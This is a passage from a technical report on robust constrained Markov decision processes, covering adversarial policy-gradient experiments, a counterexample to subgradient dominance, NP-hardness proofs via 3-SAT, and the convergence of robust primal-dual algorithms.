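4. Raise or lower the weight of this penalty according to whether the adversary was outside or inside the ball during the episode.

Bossens computes the penalty's gradient on a random batch of state-action pairs rather than on the pairs visited in the episode. Otherwise the adversary could lower its penalty by steering the system to states where it deviates little, without deviating less elsewhere. A single penalty weight covers all state-action pairs, so the method does not strictly enforce the radius for each one. Bossens reports that the limits held in practice.

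He proves that the policy's update follows the gradient of the Lagrangian for a given model and that the adversary's update follows its own gradient, but correct gradients do not guarantee a robust policy. In the two-state example with λ = 1, p = 0.5 and x = 4/19, the gradients for the policy, the adversary and the multiplier are all zero, because the Lagrangian does not depend on x or p and the utility is exactly 0.1. An adversary that starts at the nominal model could therefore stay there, even though the policy's worst-case utility is 0.051. Sampling noise would disturb this balance, and the example is extreme because reward and utility always add up to 2. But the shared dual optimum is always the optimum of a CMDP with one particular model, and a policy that is optimal for that model may be infeasible for others.

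### Bossens's comparison

Bossens compared six algorithms: his two variants, RCPG with the worst model for reward, RCPG with the worst model for the constraint, a constrained policy gradient that trains on the nominal model (CPG), and an ordinary policy gradient without constraints or robustness (PG). A uniformly random policy first generated data for estimating the nominal model and the uncertainty set. Each algorithm then trained for 5,000 episodes, in 20 independent runs. Finally, he tested the trained policies in environments with altered dynamics, 50 times per setting.

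The radius of each ball was

α(s, a) = √( (2/n) ln(2^S · S · A / δ) ),

where n is the number of observations of the pair, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ = 0.1. With this radius the set contains the true model with a probability of at least 90%. In the grid worlds the exponent was 5, because a move can only end in the current cell or one of its four neighbours.

There were three tasks:

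- **Inventory management.** The policy decides how many items to order, and the budget allows it to exceed a purchasing limit by about one item every ten steps. The tests used nine demand distributions.
- **Safe Navigation 1.** The policy has to cross a 5-by-5 grid within 200 steps. Six grey cells cost 1 each, with a budget of 3. Test 1A varied the probability that a move succeeds from 0.6 to 1, and test 1B added random displacements to between 5 and 100 state-action pairs.
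- **Safe Navigation 2.** The grid has seven cells with a cost of 0.1 and four with a cost of 1, the budget is 0.4, and the limit is 100 steps. Test 2A again varied the success probability. In test 2B half of all moves failed, and failed moves pushed the system in harmful directions.

The score is the return minus 500 times any excess over the budget. Neither the return nor the excess is discounted, and the budget is scaled to match. The table gives the means, rounded to whole numbers.

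| Algorithm | Model used in training | Inventory | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial RCPG | Learned, worst for the Lagrangian | −3,059 | −77 | −72 | −48 | −1,437 |
| RCPG, Robust Lagrangian | Worst for the Lagrangian | 32 | −191 | −274 | −317 | −1,451 |
| RCPG, robust value | Worst for reward | −3,843 | −4,826 | −4,751 | −276 | −1,825 |
| RCPG, robust constraint | Worst for the constraint | −7,812 | −200 | −735 | −31 | −1,259 |
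| CPG | Nominal | −3,977 | −134 | −124 | −259 | −1,682 |
| PG | Nominal, no constraint | −28,092 | −9,444 | −8,686 | −512 | −2,396 |

Adversarial RCPG came first or second in every test, which Bossens presents as the main result. The third formulation, RCPG with the worst model for reward, beat the non-robust CPG only on the inventory task, and there by far less than the spread between runs. In test 1A it scored −4,826 ± 4,538, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the average. Its poor results may be due to unstable training as well as to the formulation. Bossens found that all the RCPG versions oscillated during training on the inventory task and Safe Navigation 1, whereas Adversarial RCPG improved smoothly on Safe Navigation 1.

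An algorithm could rank well even if it broke the constraint or learned a useless policy. In test 1A, RCPG with the worst model for the constraint scored exactly −200 with no variation, presumably because each step has a reward of −1 and the policy never reached the goal in 200 steps. It satisfied the constraint by avoiding the grey cells. If each step also has a reward of −1 in the second grid, no return there can be below −100. In that case, even the best algorithm in test 2B, where all scores were below −1,250, exceeded its budget by more than 2 on average.

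Many of the test environments also lay outside the uncertainty sets. In Safe Navigation 2, Bossens estimated the nominal model from 10,000 episodes in which every move succeeded, and obtained radii between 0.03 and 0.085. Lowering the success probability to 0.9 moves the next-state distribution by 0.2 in the 1-norm, and lowering it to 0.6 moves it by 0.8. Even a policy that solved the RCMDP exactly would have had no worst-case guarantee on these tests. In Safe Navigation 1, the radii ranged from 0.25 to 0.7 around a success probability of about 0.8, so more of the tests were within the set.

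During testing, the policies always took their most probable action, which Bossens says improved performance. But a constrained problem may have no optimal deterministic policy. In the two-state example, the optimal policy takes a1 with probability 8/19, which is less than one half, so its deterministic version would never take a1 and would have no utility.

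## How hard it is to find a feasible or near-optimal policy

Policy-gradient methods, such as the six algorithms that Bossens compared, improve a policy in many small steps. This works in an ordinary MDP under mild conditions, because a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Papers from 2023 onwards claimed the same for robust MDPs with almost any uncertainty set, and one method for RCMDPs relied on that claim, but it turned out to be false. Just finding a policy that satisfies many robust constraints can be intractable, even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular.

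### Stationary points and subgradient dominance

Kitamura and colleagues refuted the claim in their 2026 paper, which minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. Let J(π) be the highest expected discounted cost of a policy π over all models in the uncertainty set, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Where a single model gives the highest cost, the gradient of J is the gradient of the expected cost under that model. At a kink, where several models tie for the highest cost, J has subgradients, which are the gradients under the tied models and all weighted averages of them.

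Projected subgradient descent takes a step of size η against a subgradient and then moves the result to the nearest valid action probabilities. It needs only a worst-case model for the current policy, so it can handle a short list of models, for which dynamic programming generally fails.

To measure how far a policy is from being stationary, let

G(π) = min over subgradients g of max over π′ of Σ [π(a | s) − π′(a | s)] g(s, a).

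The inner maximum is the largest saving that a linear approximation with slope g predicts for any change of policy. A policy with G(π) = 0 is stationary. J is subgradient-dominant if, for some constant D and every policy π,

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ D · G(π),

where π* is an optimal policy. Every stationary policy is then optimal, and a nearly stationary one is nearly optimal. With a single model, this holds for D = 1/((1 − γ) min μ(s)), provided that the process can start in every state.

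In general, subgradient descent is guaranteed only to come close to a nearly stationary point. If dominance holds, it is guaranteed to find an ε-optimal policy after on the order of ε⁻⁴ updates. Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that dominance holds for every closed set of transition models. Kitamura, Kozuno and co-authors made a similar claim, also covering uncertain costs, for their epigraph method, which solves an RCMDP by a bisection search for the lowest achievable objective cost. Neither claim seemed to contradict the known hardness of evaluating a policy, because both assumed the algorithm is given exact subgradients.

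### A trap with two models

The counterexample has three states, here called left, right and toll, and two actions. Leaving the toll state incurs a cost of 1, and everything else has zero cost. The discount factor is 0.9. The process starts in left or right with probability 0.45 each and in toll with probability 0.1.

Under the first model, P₁, action a1 keeps the agent in left, and a2 moves it from left to toll. In right, a1 moves the agent to left, and a2 keeps it in right. The toll state leads to right. The second model, P₂, is the same with left and right swapped.

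Always taking a1 costs 0.1 under both models. Under P₁, for example, the process settles in left and incurs a cost only if it started in toll. No policy can do better, because starting in toll always costs 1. Always taking a2 costs 0.1 + 0.45 · 0.9 = 0.505 under both models, because starting in the wrong one of the two states also incurs the toll one step later.

The next table shows the cost of taking one action and then a2 for ever. (For this example, 0.505, 0.1 and the bound of 3η below come from Kitamura and colleagues, while the other figures are new calculations.)

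| State and first action | Cost under P₁ | Cost under P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left, a1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Left, a2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Right, a1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Right, a2 | 0 | 0.90 |

Suppose a policy that always takes a2 changes slightly and takes a1 with probability x in left and y in right. Under P₁, the change in left saves a little by postponing the toll, but the change in right takes the process out of a state where it could have stayed for free. The process spends far more time in right than in left under P₁, so the harm is much larger than the saving. To first order, the cost changes by

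−0.04x + 7.33y under P₁, and 7.33x − 0.04y under P₂.

The robust cost rises by the larger of the two amounts, which is at least their average, about 3.64(x + y). Any small change from always taking a2 therefore raises the cost, so that policy is a strict local minimum. If the probability of a1 rises equally in both states, the robust cost climbs to about 1.94 near the halfway point before falling to 0.1 at the optimal policy.

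If subgradient descent starts from this policy with the gradient of P₁, it raises x to about 0.02η and leaves y at 0. Now P₂ is the worst model, and a step using its gradient returns x to 0 and raises y to about 0.02η. P₁ is then the worst again, so the policy goes back and forth. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for small enough η, the action probabilities never move more than 3η from where they started, whichever subgradients the algorithm picks.

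*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) had already given such an example, a three-stage problem with two models in which a strict local minimum has a cost of 0 and the best policy has a cost of −1.

The example also shows where the proof behind the epigraph method went wrong. The proof first correctly bounds J(π) − J(π*) by D times the smallest saving that the gradient of any tied model predicts. In the example, each of the two gradients predicts a saving of about 0.04 and D is 100, so the bound is about 4, well above the true difference of 0.405. The proof then assumes that the smallest predicted saving stays the same when weighted averages of the gradients are included. But the equal average of the two gradients predicts that a1 does harm in both states, so the smallest predicted saving falls to 0.

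Wang, Ho and Petrik made a different mistake in their proof, which bounds a non-negative difference in cost by a quantity that cannot be positive when all costs are non-negative. An erratum to the epigraph paper had reported the errors in both proofs but gave no counterexample.

### From logical formulas to robust MDPs

A local minimum defeats one algorithm, and another might still succeed. Kitamura and colleagues rule this out for large problems by proving that the task is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve many problems for which nobody has found one. For a finite list of transition models with known costs, finding an ε-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard for any

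ε < 0.5γ³/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.645 and the total cost is at most 10, so even coming within a third of the full range is hard.

The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The corresponding robust MDP has one transition model per clause and works as follows:

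1. From the starting state, the model for clause m leads to a state for clause m.
2. There the policy picks one of the three variables in the clause, and the process moves to the state for that variable.
3. In the variable's state the policy chooses true or false. If this value satisfies the clause, the process moves to a free state for ever. Otherwise it moves to a state that costs 1 at every step.

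Several clauses can lead to the same variable, but a stationary policy must act the same way there whichever clause came before. Its choices therefore amount to an assignment. If an assignment satisfies the whole formula, the corresponding policy has zero cost under every model. If no assignment does, then for any policy, the assignment that gives each variable its more probable value fails some clause. At each of that clause's three variables, the policy takes the wrong action at least half the time. The cost begins at the third step, so under that clause's model it is at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). An algorithm that always came closer than this to the optimum could therefore be used to decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

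Evaluating a policy is easy for such a list, so the difficulty lies entirely in the choice of policy.

Li proved that exact optimisation is NP-hard even with only two models, by reduction from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. In his construction, the robust cost can be as low as half the total of the n numbers if and only if such a split exists. The result does not extend to approximate optimisation, because a policy that tosses a coin at every choice comes within n/4 of that minimum. The splitting problem is hard only when the numbers are very large, which makes n/4 negligible in comparison.

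### Many constraints over a rectangular set

An RCMDP with a rectangular set looks easier, because dynamic programming computes every robust value. But several constraints can take over the role of the list of models. A policy is feasible when the largest of its robust constraint costs is within the limit. Minimising this largest cost is a robust MDP in which the adversary picks the cost function as well as the transitions. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding an ε-optimal policy for such a problem is NP-hard for any

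ε < γ²/(2(2 − γ)),

which is 0.368 at γ = 0.9. They also prove that deciding whether an RCMDP with an (s,a)-rectangular set has any feasible stationary policy is NP-hard.

The second proof keeps the clause and variable states, but only the first transition is uncertain. The adversary independently chooses a clause state for each action in the starting state. The variable states are absorbing, and the value of a clause now determines costs instead of transitions.

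Each clause has its own constraint cost. The cost for clause m is 1/(2 − γ), or about 0.91, in that clause's own state. In the states of the clause's three variables, it is 0.91 per step if the policy chooses the value that satisfies the clause and 1 per step otherwise. It is zero everywhere else. An adversary maximising the cost for clause m must therefore choose clause m, because the total from that clause's state is at least 9.09, while the total from any other clause's state is at most 9.

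If the formula is satisfiable, some policy keeps every robust cost at 8.18; otherwise, every policy has at least one robust cost of 8.55 or more. With all the limits set at 8.18, the RCMDP is therefore feasible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Allowing violations of less than 0.368 does not help, because an algorithm would still have to tell the two cases apart.

This proof uses one constraint for each clause of the formula, so it doesn't settle the case of a single constraint. In that case, if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, we can easily check feasibility by maximising the robust utility with dynamic programming and comparing the result with the threshold. It is still unsettled whether finding a near-optimal feasible policy is hard. Deciding whether a policy can reach a given robust reward under one constraint has the same form as deciding whether two constraints can hold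 together, and the proof does not cover a fixed number of constraints. Li's result for two models does not settle the question either, because his uncertainty set is not rectangular.

### Policies with memory

Both constructions of Kitamura and colleagues depend on the restriction to stationary policies. A policy with memory can take into account which clause state it has passed through, so in a variable's state it can choose the value that satisfies that clause, even if another clause requires the opposite value. In the first construction, such a policy never incurs a cost. In the second, it satisfies every constraint, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

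Memory does not make such problems easy in general. In *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017) studied MDPs in which each transition probability can lie anywhere in its own interval. They sought a policy that meets several requirements for all allowed probabilities, such as reaching a target with at least a given probability or keeping a total reward above a bound. The policy may randomise and depend on the whole history. They proved this problem PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. The result does not carry over directly to the RCMDP defined here because the rewards are undiscounted sums, but it concerns the same kind of feasibility question over a rectangular set.

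### Hardness without a duality gap

Neither the duality gap nor this hardness implies the other. The two-state example has a positive gap, yet we can find its best stationary policy with a short calculation.

The RCMDPs in the hardness proof show that finding a feasible policy can be NP-hard even when the duality gap is zero. Their objective is zero for every policy, so any feasible policy is optimal. If the formula is satisfiable, a feasible policy exists and setting all multipliers to zero solves the dual, so there is no gap. The problem remains NP-hard under Slater's condition. If every constraint limit is raised by 0.1, some policy is strictly feasible when the formula is satisfiable, and there is still no feasible policy when it is not.

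The same instances limit what strong duality for mixture policies can achieve. Each round of the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues requires a best response to the current multipliers. If all the multipliers are equal, the best response minimises the sum of the robust constraint costs. This sum is at least 8.18 per clause, with equality exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Computing an exact best response would therefore solve 3-SAT, even though mixture policies have no duality gap.

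### Two conditions that restore dominance

Subgradient descent does succeed for many robust MDPs. Kitamura and colleagues prove that J is subgradient-dominant, with the same D as for a single model, if the process can start in every state and one of two conditions holds:

- **Unique worst transitions.** For every policy, all tied worst cases share one transition model. They may still differ in their costs.
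- **A robust action-value function.** For every policy, one of the tied worst cases gives the highest expected cost for every state and first action at once.

The proof starts from the fact that, for each tied worst case i,

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π*),

because π* may do even worse under some other model. The right-hand side equals

Σ dᵢ*(s) π*(a | s) Aᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where dᵢ*(s) is the discounted share of time that π* spends in s, and Aᵢ(s, a) is the saving from taking a once in s and then returning to π. Since the bound holds for every tied case, it also holds for any weighted average of them.

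If all the tied cases share their transitions, they also share the weights d*(s), so we can average the savings state by state. Replacing the time π* spends in each state with the time π spends there introduces a factor of at most 1/((1 − γ)μ(s)). The resulting bound is D times the saving that an averaged gradient predicts, as dominance requires. In the trap, the transitions differ, so in each state a large harm under one model outweighs a small saving under the other.

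The second condition also avoids this conflict, because any action that improves on π in the case with the highest action values improves on it at least as much in all the others. In the trap, a robust action-value function would have to give a2 the value 0.90 in both left and right, but each model gives a2 that value in only one of them.

The first condition covers every problem with known transitions and uncertain costs. An ordinary CMDP is closely related to such problems, since under Slater's condition it is equivalent to a robust problem whose uncertain parameters are the multipliers (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*). The condition also holds if the adversary incurs a penalty for deviating from the nominal model and this penalty leaves it with a single best choice. For a finite list of transition models, however, the condition covers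 little beyond ordinary MDPs. Li proved for known costs that if the worst model in such a list is unique for every policy, it is the same model for all policies, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. This is because the worst model can change between two policies only if two models tie at some intermediate policy, which uniqueness rules out.

The second condition covers (s,a)-rectangular sets. It also covers r-rectangular sets when costs depend only on the current state and action. In Grand-Clément's setting, where rewards may also depend on the next state, even evaluating a policy is NP-hard for r-rectangular sets with a single factor.

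For an RCMDP with an (s,a)-rectangular set, each robust cost is therefore subgradient-dominant on its own, and subgradient descent can find a feasible policy if there is only one constraint. The maximum of several robust costs may violate both conditions, because each cost can have its own worst transitions. Unless P = NP, this maximum cannot in general be subgradient-dominant with a constant D that grows only polynomially with problem size.

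Even where dominance holds, the guarantee is weak in practice. The bound on the number of updates is of the order

A⁴ S² ε⁻⁴ (min μ)⁻⁴ (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸,

with S states and A actions. At γ = 0.9 the last factor alone is 10¹⁸. For a single model, known bounds grow only as ε⁻¹, and Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether the slower rate is unavoidable.

*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes the challenge to subgradient dominance and avoids the general claim. It relies instead on separate dominance conditions for the policy and the adversary, and on a limit on how much the transition model may change between the adversary's updates.

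### The open s-rectangular case

Neither condition covers s-rectangular sets in general, although dynamic programming solves unconstrained problems with such sets efficiently. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that subgradient dominance holds for these sets too. They support this with a small example in which one action stays in a zero-cost state and the other leads to a permanent cost of 1 per step. The adversary decides which action does which, and the best policy takes each action half the time. At that policy the two models give the same cost and neither has the higher action values throughout, so both conditions fail. The robust cost is still subgradient-dominant, with D = 1.

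In a remark, Li outlined a possible proof of dominance for closed, convex s-rectangular sets, without working out the details. The idea is to replace the adversary's set with a slightly smaller one that has no flat sides or corners, so that the adversary's worst choice is unique. Dominance would then follow for the smaller set, and letting the difference between the two sets shrink to zero would extend it to the original.

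### Other sources of hardness

Older hardness results for robust MDPs, such as the theorem of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, often concern evaluating a fixed policy. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), their construction uses many linear constraints to link the transition probabilities.

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) limited the number of states in which the model may deviate from its nominal values. They state that deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given value is then NP-hard, even if the model's possible values in each state form a line segment. Unlike the 3-SAT constructions, this result also covers policies with memory. Kitamura and colleagues point out that the proof of an approximate version is not publicly available and that the difficulty might come from evaluating policies.

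Li suggests avoiding the hardness by letting the adversary choose a new model at every step, in response to what has happened so far. Dynamic programming then works for any convex, closed and bounded uncertainty set that an algorithm can efficiently separate from points outside it, but the guarantee is more pessimistic. This does not avoid the hardness for RCMDPs with many constraints, because the hard instances already have an (s,a)-rectangular set.

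Rectangularity also does not help with regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for the true model. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that finding a stationary policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. Even checking a given policy's regret is hard, because the adversary must use the same model for both policies being compared.

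## Primal-dual and Lagrangian policy-gradient algorithms

For a single constraint and an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, no known hardness result rules out an efficient algorithm. Most researchers have adapted the method used for CMDPs, where the model is known, which updates the policy and the multiplier in turn, each along the gradient of the Lagrangian. This method can find the optimum in a CMDP. In an RCMDP, the theorems usually guarantee only a stationary point, where neither update would change anything but the policy may still be poor.

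### The robust primal-dual algorithm

Wang and colleagues call their method Robust Primal-Dual (RPD). Let R_w(θ) and U_w(θ) be the robust reward and utility values of a policy with parameters θ, each under its own worst model. Each iteration makes two updates:

1. λ ← λ − β [ U_w(θ) − b + ρλ ], then cut off at 0 from below and at a cap Λ from above.
2. θ ← θ + α [ ∇R_w(θ) + λ∇U_w(θ) ], then moved to the nearest allowed parameters.

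Apart from the cap Λ and the term ρλ, these are the usual primal-dual updates.

The cap comes from Slater's condition, which bounds the optimal multiplier. With a worst-case margin of ζ, the bound is 1/(ζ(1 − γ)), and Wang and colleagues use twice this value. In the two-state example, where ζ = 11/90, their cap is about 32.7, while the optimal multiplier is 27/11, or about 2.45. (All numbers for the two-state example in this section are new calculations.)

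The term ρλ makes the best multiplier for a given policy change gradually with the policy. That multiplier is (b − U_w)/ρ, clipped to [0, Λ]. Without the term, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the best multiplier jumps from 0 when the policy has slack to Λ when it violates the constraint. The algorithm shrinks ρ over time so that the term does not distort the final answer.

Wang and colleagues measure progress by the gradient mapping, which is the change each update would make without the ρ term, divided by that update's step size. It equals the gradient unless a limit on λ or θ blocks the move. If the gradients of the Lagrangian change smoothly with θ and λ, at least one of the first O(ε⁻⁴) iterates has a gradient mapping of size at most 2ε.

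### When a stationary point is feasible

A stationary point of the Lagrangian need not satisfy the constraint, so Wang and colleagues prove feasibility separately. The policy misses the threshold by at most 2ε if a multiplier step without the ρ term, taken from the nearly stationary iterate, lands at or above 0 and below the cap. Their printed proof gives only a 4ε bound, but 2ε follows directly. When the step stays within those limits, the multiplier's part of the gradient mapping is exactly U_w − b, which is therefore at most 2ε in size.

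This argument fails when the multiplier reaches its cap. The multiplier would have to rise further to push the policy towards the constraint, but it cannot, so the iterate can look stationary while the policy is still infeasible. The paper's remark that the algorithm always returns a robustly feasible policy is therefore stronger than the proposition.

A higher cap can exclude such points. Suppose the policy is a table of action probabilities, the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and the process starts in each state with probability at least μ_min. At a stationary point with λ = Λ, no change of policy can raise ΛU_w, to first order, by more than it lowers R_w, which is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The subgradient dominance that Kitamura and colleagues proved for a single robust value then implies that U_w is within 1/(Λ(1 − γ)³μ_min) of its maximum. An infeasible policy has a U_w more than ζ below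 that maximum, so a cap of at least 1/(ζ(1 − γ)³μ_min) rules out infeasible stationary points.

This derivation is new to this report, and the cap it gives is impractical. With γ = 0.99 and 100 equally likely starting states, the cap is 500,000 times that of Wang and colleagues, and their bound on the number of iterations contains a term proportional to Λ⁴.

For the contamination set, the robust values have kinks, so Wang and colleagues apply RPD to smoothed values, which they estimate with robust temporal-difference learning. Each of the ε⁻⁴ iterations requires an estimation error of order ε², which takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, so the total is of order ε⁻⁸ samples.

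### What stationarity is worth in the two-state example

The best stationary policy for the robust two-state example takes a1 with probability x = 8/19 and meets the threshold of 0.1 exactly. At x = 8/19, the derivative with respect to x is −0.559 for the robust reward and 0.226 for the robust utility. These cancel when the multiplier is 300/121 (about 2.479), so the policy and multiplier form a stationary pair.

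No other pair is stationary. At x = 0 the utility falls short of the constraint, so the multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes 3 the policy moves away. At x = 1 the constraint is slack, so the multiplier keeps falling, and once it drops below about 2.01 the policy moves away. At any other x except 8/19, the multiplier moves until it reaches 0 or the cap, and at either limit the policy still has a direction in which to improve.

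Yet x = 8/19 is the lowest point of the Lagrangian at that multiplier, so gradient ascent moves away from it. Starting slightly below it, ascent ends at x = 0, which is infeasible. Starting slightly above, it ends at x = 1, where the guaranteed reward is only 1.455.

RPD updates the policy and the multiplier together, so the outcome depends on their relative speed. Suppose ρ is zero and the policy moves much faster than the multiplier. From x = 0, the multiplier climbs to 3, and the policy jumps to x = 1. The multiplier then falls to 2.01, and the policy jumps back to x = 0. This cycle repeats forever, with the policy spending 45% of the time at x = 1, the same proportion as in the optimal mixture of the two policies. Stopping at an arbitrary moment returns either x = 0 or x = 1.

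The step sizes in the theorem have the opposite effect. The multiplier's step size stays constant, while the policy's shrinks roughly as t^(−1/2) and ρ as t^(−1/4), where t counts iterations. The multiplier therefore has time to settle near (b − U_w)/ρ before the policy has moved much, and the policy in effect climbs

R_w − (shortfall)²/(2ρ),

where the shortfall is the amount by which U_w is below the threshold. This is the robust reward minus a penalty for violating the constraint, and its peak approaches x = 8/19 as ρ shrinks. With ρ = 0.01, the utility at the peak is about 0.026 too low, and with ρ = 0.001 it is 0.0025 too low. The slow decay of ρ also explains the ε⁻⁴ in the theorem, since making ρ ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many iterations.

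Wang and colleagues present RPD as a method for the dual problem, whose optimum differs from the primal optimum in this example. But a stationary pair satisfies the same first-order conditions whether the policy or the multiplier is chosen first. Since only one pair is stationary here, their theorem implies that some iterate comes close to the best stationary policy, despite the duality gap.

Larger problems can have stationary pairs that are far from optimal. The three-state trap of Kitamura and colleagues becomes an RCMDP if we add a constraint that every policy satisfies with slack. The multiplier is then 0, and the policy that always takes a2 remains a strict local minimum with a cost of 0.505, although 0.1 is achievable. The objective has a kink at this policy, so the theorem's smoothness assumption fails there, but smoothing the kink slightly would still leave a local minimum nearby.

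### The dispute over RCPG's gradient

Wang and colleagues describe the earlier algorithms of Russel, Mankowitz and their co-authors as heuristics. In their account, these methods estimate robust values correctly but insert them into the ordinary policy-gradient formula, which does not account for how the worst model changes with the policy. The update in RCPG, the algorithm of Russel and colleagues, would therefore not follow the gradient of the robust value and might not improve the policy.

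Ignoring that change is not an error in itself. Kitamura and colleagues state the general rule: where a single model is the worst, the gradient of the robust value is the gradient under that model, held fixed. A small change in the policy may shift the worst model, but the value is already at its minimum over the models, so the shift has no first-order effect. In a table of action probabilities, the entry for action a in state s is

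d(s) Q(s, a)/(1 − γ),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time in s and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and then following the policy. Both must come from the worst model.

An update that combines a robust Q with visit frequencies from the nominal model can therefore use the wrong gradient. In the two-state example at x = 8/19, with p = 0.75, choosing a1 once instead of a0 raises the utility by 0.119, and the process makes 1.90 discounted visits to s0. The correct utility gradient is the product of these, 0.226. Using the nominal model's 1.81 visits instead gives 0.215. For reward, the same substitution changes the gradient from −0.559 to −0.586.

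The two gradients then cancel at a multiplier of 2.73 instead of 2.48. This does little harm here, because s0 is the only state with a choice of actions and the multiplier can compensate for a wrong scale. With choices in several states, wrong frequencies give too much weight to states that the policy rarely visits under the worst model and too little to those it visits often, so the update may point in the wrong direction.

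By this standard, the printed RCPG algorithm is better than the criticism suggests, because it draws each next state from the estimated worst distribution and so its episodes have that model's visit frequencies. The more serious problem remains, which is that it takes both the cost and the constraint cost from the same model.

The gradient formula of Wang and colleagues uses the correct state-visit frequencies. One term covers visits under the nominal model up to the first contaminated step, and a second covers visits after a jump to the lowest-valued states.

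### Experiments with RPD

Wang and colleagues compared RPD with two alternatives. The first, which they call the heuristic primal-dual method, combines the same robust value estimates with the ordinary policy gradient. The second is a primal-dual method without robustness. The uncertainty was a contamination set with δ = 0.2 or 0.3, and the main tests used three kinds of problem:

- **Garnet.** Transition probabilities, rewards and utilities are all random.
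- **Frozen-Lake.** The agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with holes and receives a reward of 20 at the far side.
- **Taxi.** A driver on a 5-by-5 map picks up a passenger and drops them off elsewhere, for a reward of 20 per trip and −1 at all other times.

The experiments also included a smaller lake and a chain of 40 states. In all the problems, the policy's estimated worst-case reward and utility were tracked during training.

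RPD and the heuristic method both reached policies that met the constraint in the worst case. The non-robust method did not, and it earned the most reward because it broke the constraint. RPD earned more worst-case reward than the heuristic method. This fits the argument about visit frequencies if the heuristic method took its frequencies from the nominal model, as an ordinary policy gradient would. It is weaker evidence about RCPG, which samples from the worst model.

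The utilities in Taxi, and those in Frozen-Lake outside the holes and the goal, were random numbers between 0 and 1. The constraint therefore had no connection with safety or the task, and the experiments did not test the typical case in which a faster route is also more dangerous. The bands in the plots come from evaluating each stored policy 30 times, so they show evaluation noise, not variation between training runs.

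### Gradients that cancel

Gradient steps can stop at a bad policy even with exact gradients and the right multiplier. Kitamura and colleagues proved this in their epigraph paper. They later withdrew the guarantee for the method they proposed there, but the erratum does not list this theorem among the results it corrects.

They minimise costs, so for them the Lagrangian is the robust objective cost plus λ times the robust constraint cost in excess of its limit. The theorem states that for every discount factor above 0 there is an RCMDP with just two transition models, a multiplier and a policy with these properties:

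- The policy is a strict local minimum of the Lagrangian for that multiplier, whatever the constraint limit is.
- Its Lagrangian is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) above the global minimum. At γ = 0.9 the difference is about 1.69, where a discounted cost can be at most 10.
- For some constraint limit, the multiplier is optimal for the dual problem.

The process can start in any state, so unvisited states do not cause the trap. In the example, the first model is the worst case for the objective and the second is the worst case for the constraint. Suppose the policy always takes a2. Switching to a1 lowers the objective cost under the first model but raises the constraint cost under the second, and with a multiplier of 1 the two effects cancel.

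The summed gradient has the same value for every action in a state. Because action probabilities add up to 1, shifting probability from one action to another does not change the Lagrangian to first order. Always taking a1 would give a lower Lagrangian, but no small step reaches that policy. A slight change to the example makes the current policy a strict local minimum.

Because the trap exists for every limit, we can set the limit equal to the policy's own constraint cost. The multiplier then does not change either, so an algorithm like RPD that starts at this policy and multiplier stays there. The theorem does not establish whether a better feasible policy exists for that limit.

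The two-state example has the same kind of conflict, although its uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. For multipliers between 2.01 and 3, the starting point determines whether gradient ascent ends at x = 0 or x = 1.

| Multiplier λ | Ascent ends at x = 0 if it starts below | Lagrangian at x = 0 | Lagrangian at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.73 | 1.780 | 1.723 |
| 2.479 | 0.42 | 1.752 | 1.758 |
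| 2.9 | 0.07 | 1.710 | 1.809 |

At λ = 2.2, policy-gradient ascent starting from a policy that takes a1 with probability 0.8 converges to x = 1, even though x = 0 has a higher Lagrangian. This cannot happen with a single known model, because the Lagrangian is then the value of an ordinary MDP.

Kitamura and colleagues also tested a generic Lagrangian method that alternates between a policy-gradient subroutine and a gradient step on the multipliers. They ran it on randomly generated problems with five constraints and averaged the results over ten random seeds. With a rectangular uncertainty set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the method failed to find a feasible policy. With an uncertainty set of five models, a version that averages the action probabilities of all policies found so far failed instead.

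For a single known model, averaging the occupancy measures approached the optimum, but averaging the action probabilities did not. Occupancy measures cannot be averaged this way under model uncertainty, because a policy has a different occupancy measure under each model.

### Mirror descent with a learned adversary

Bossens and Nitanda avoid adding gradients from different models by giving the reward and the constraints one shared adversary. Their algorithm extends a primal-dual method for CMDPs and repeats the following steps, with all quantities written as costs:

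1. Improve the policy by a few steps of mirror descent against the current model.
2. Improve the adversary by mirror ascent. It changes the transition model to raise the Lagrangian, stays inside the uncertainty set and pays a penalty for moving far from its previous model.
3. Estimate the constraint costs under the new policy and model, and update the multipliers.

Mirror descent is gradient descent with a different measure of distance. For policies, Bossens and Nitanda use a form of the KL divergence, so the update multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. With the step size in their theorem, it becomes

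new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(−Q(s, a)/κ),

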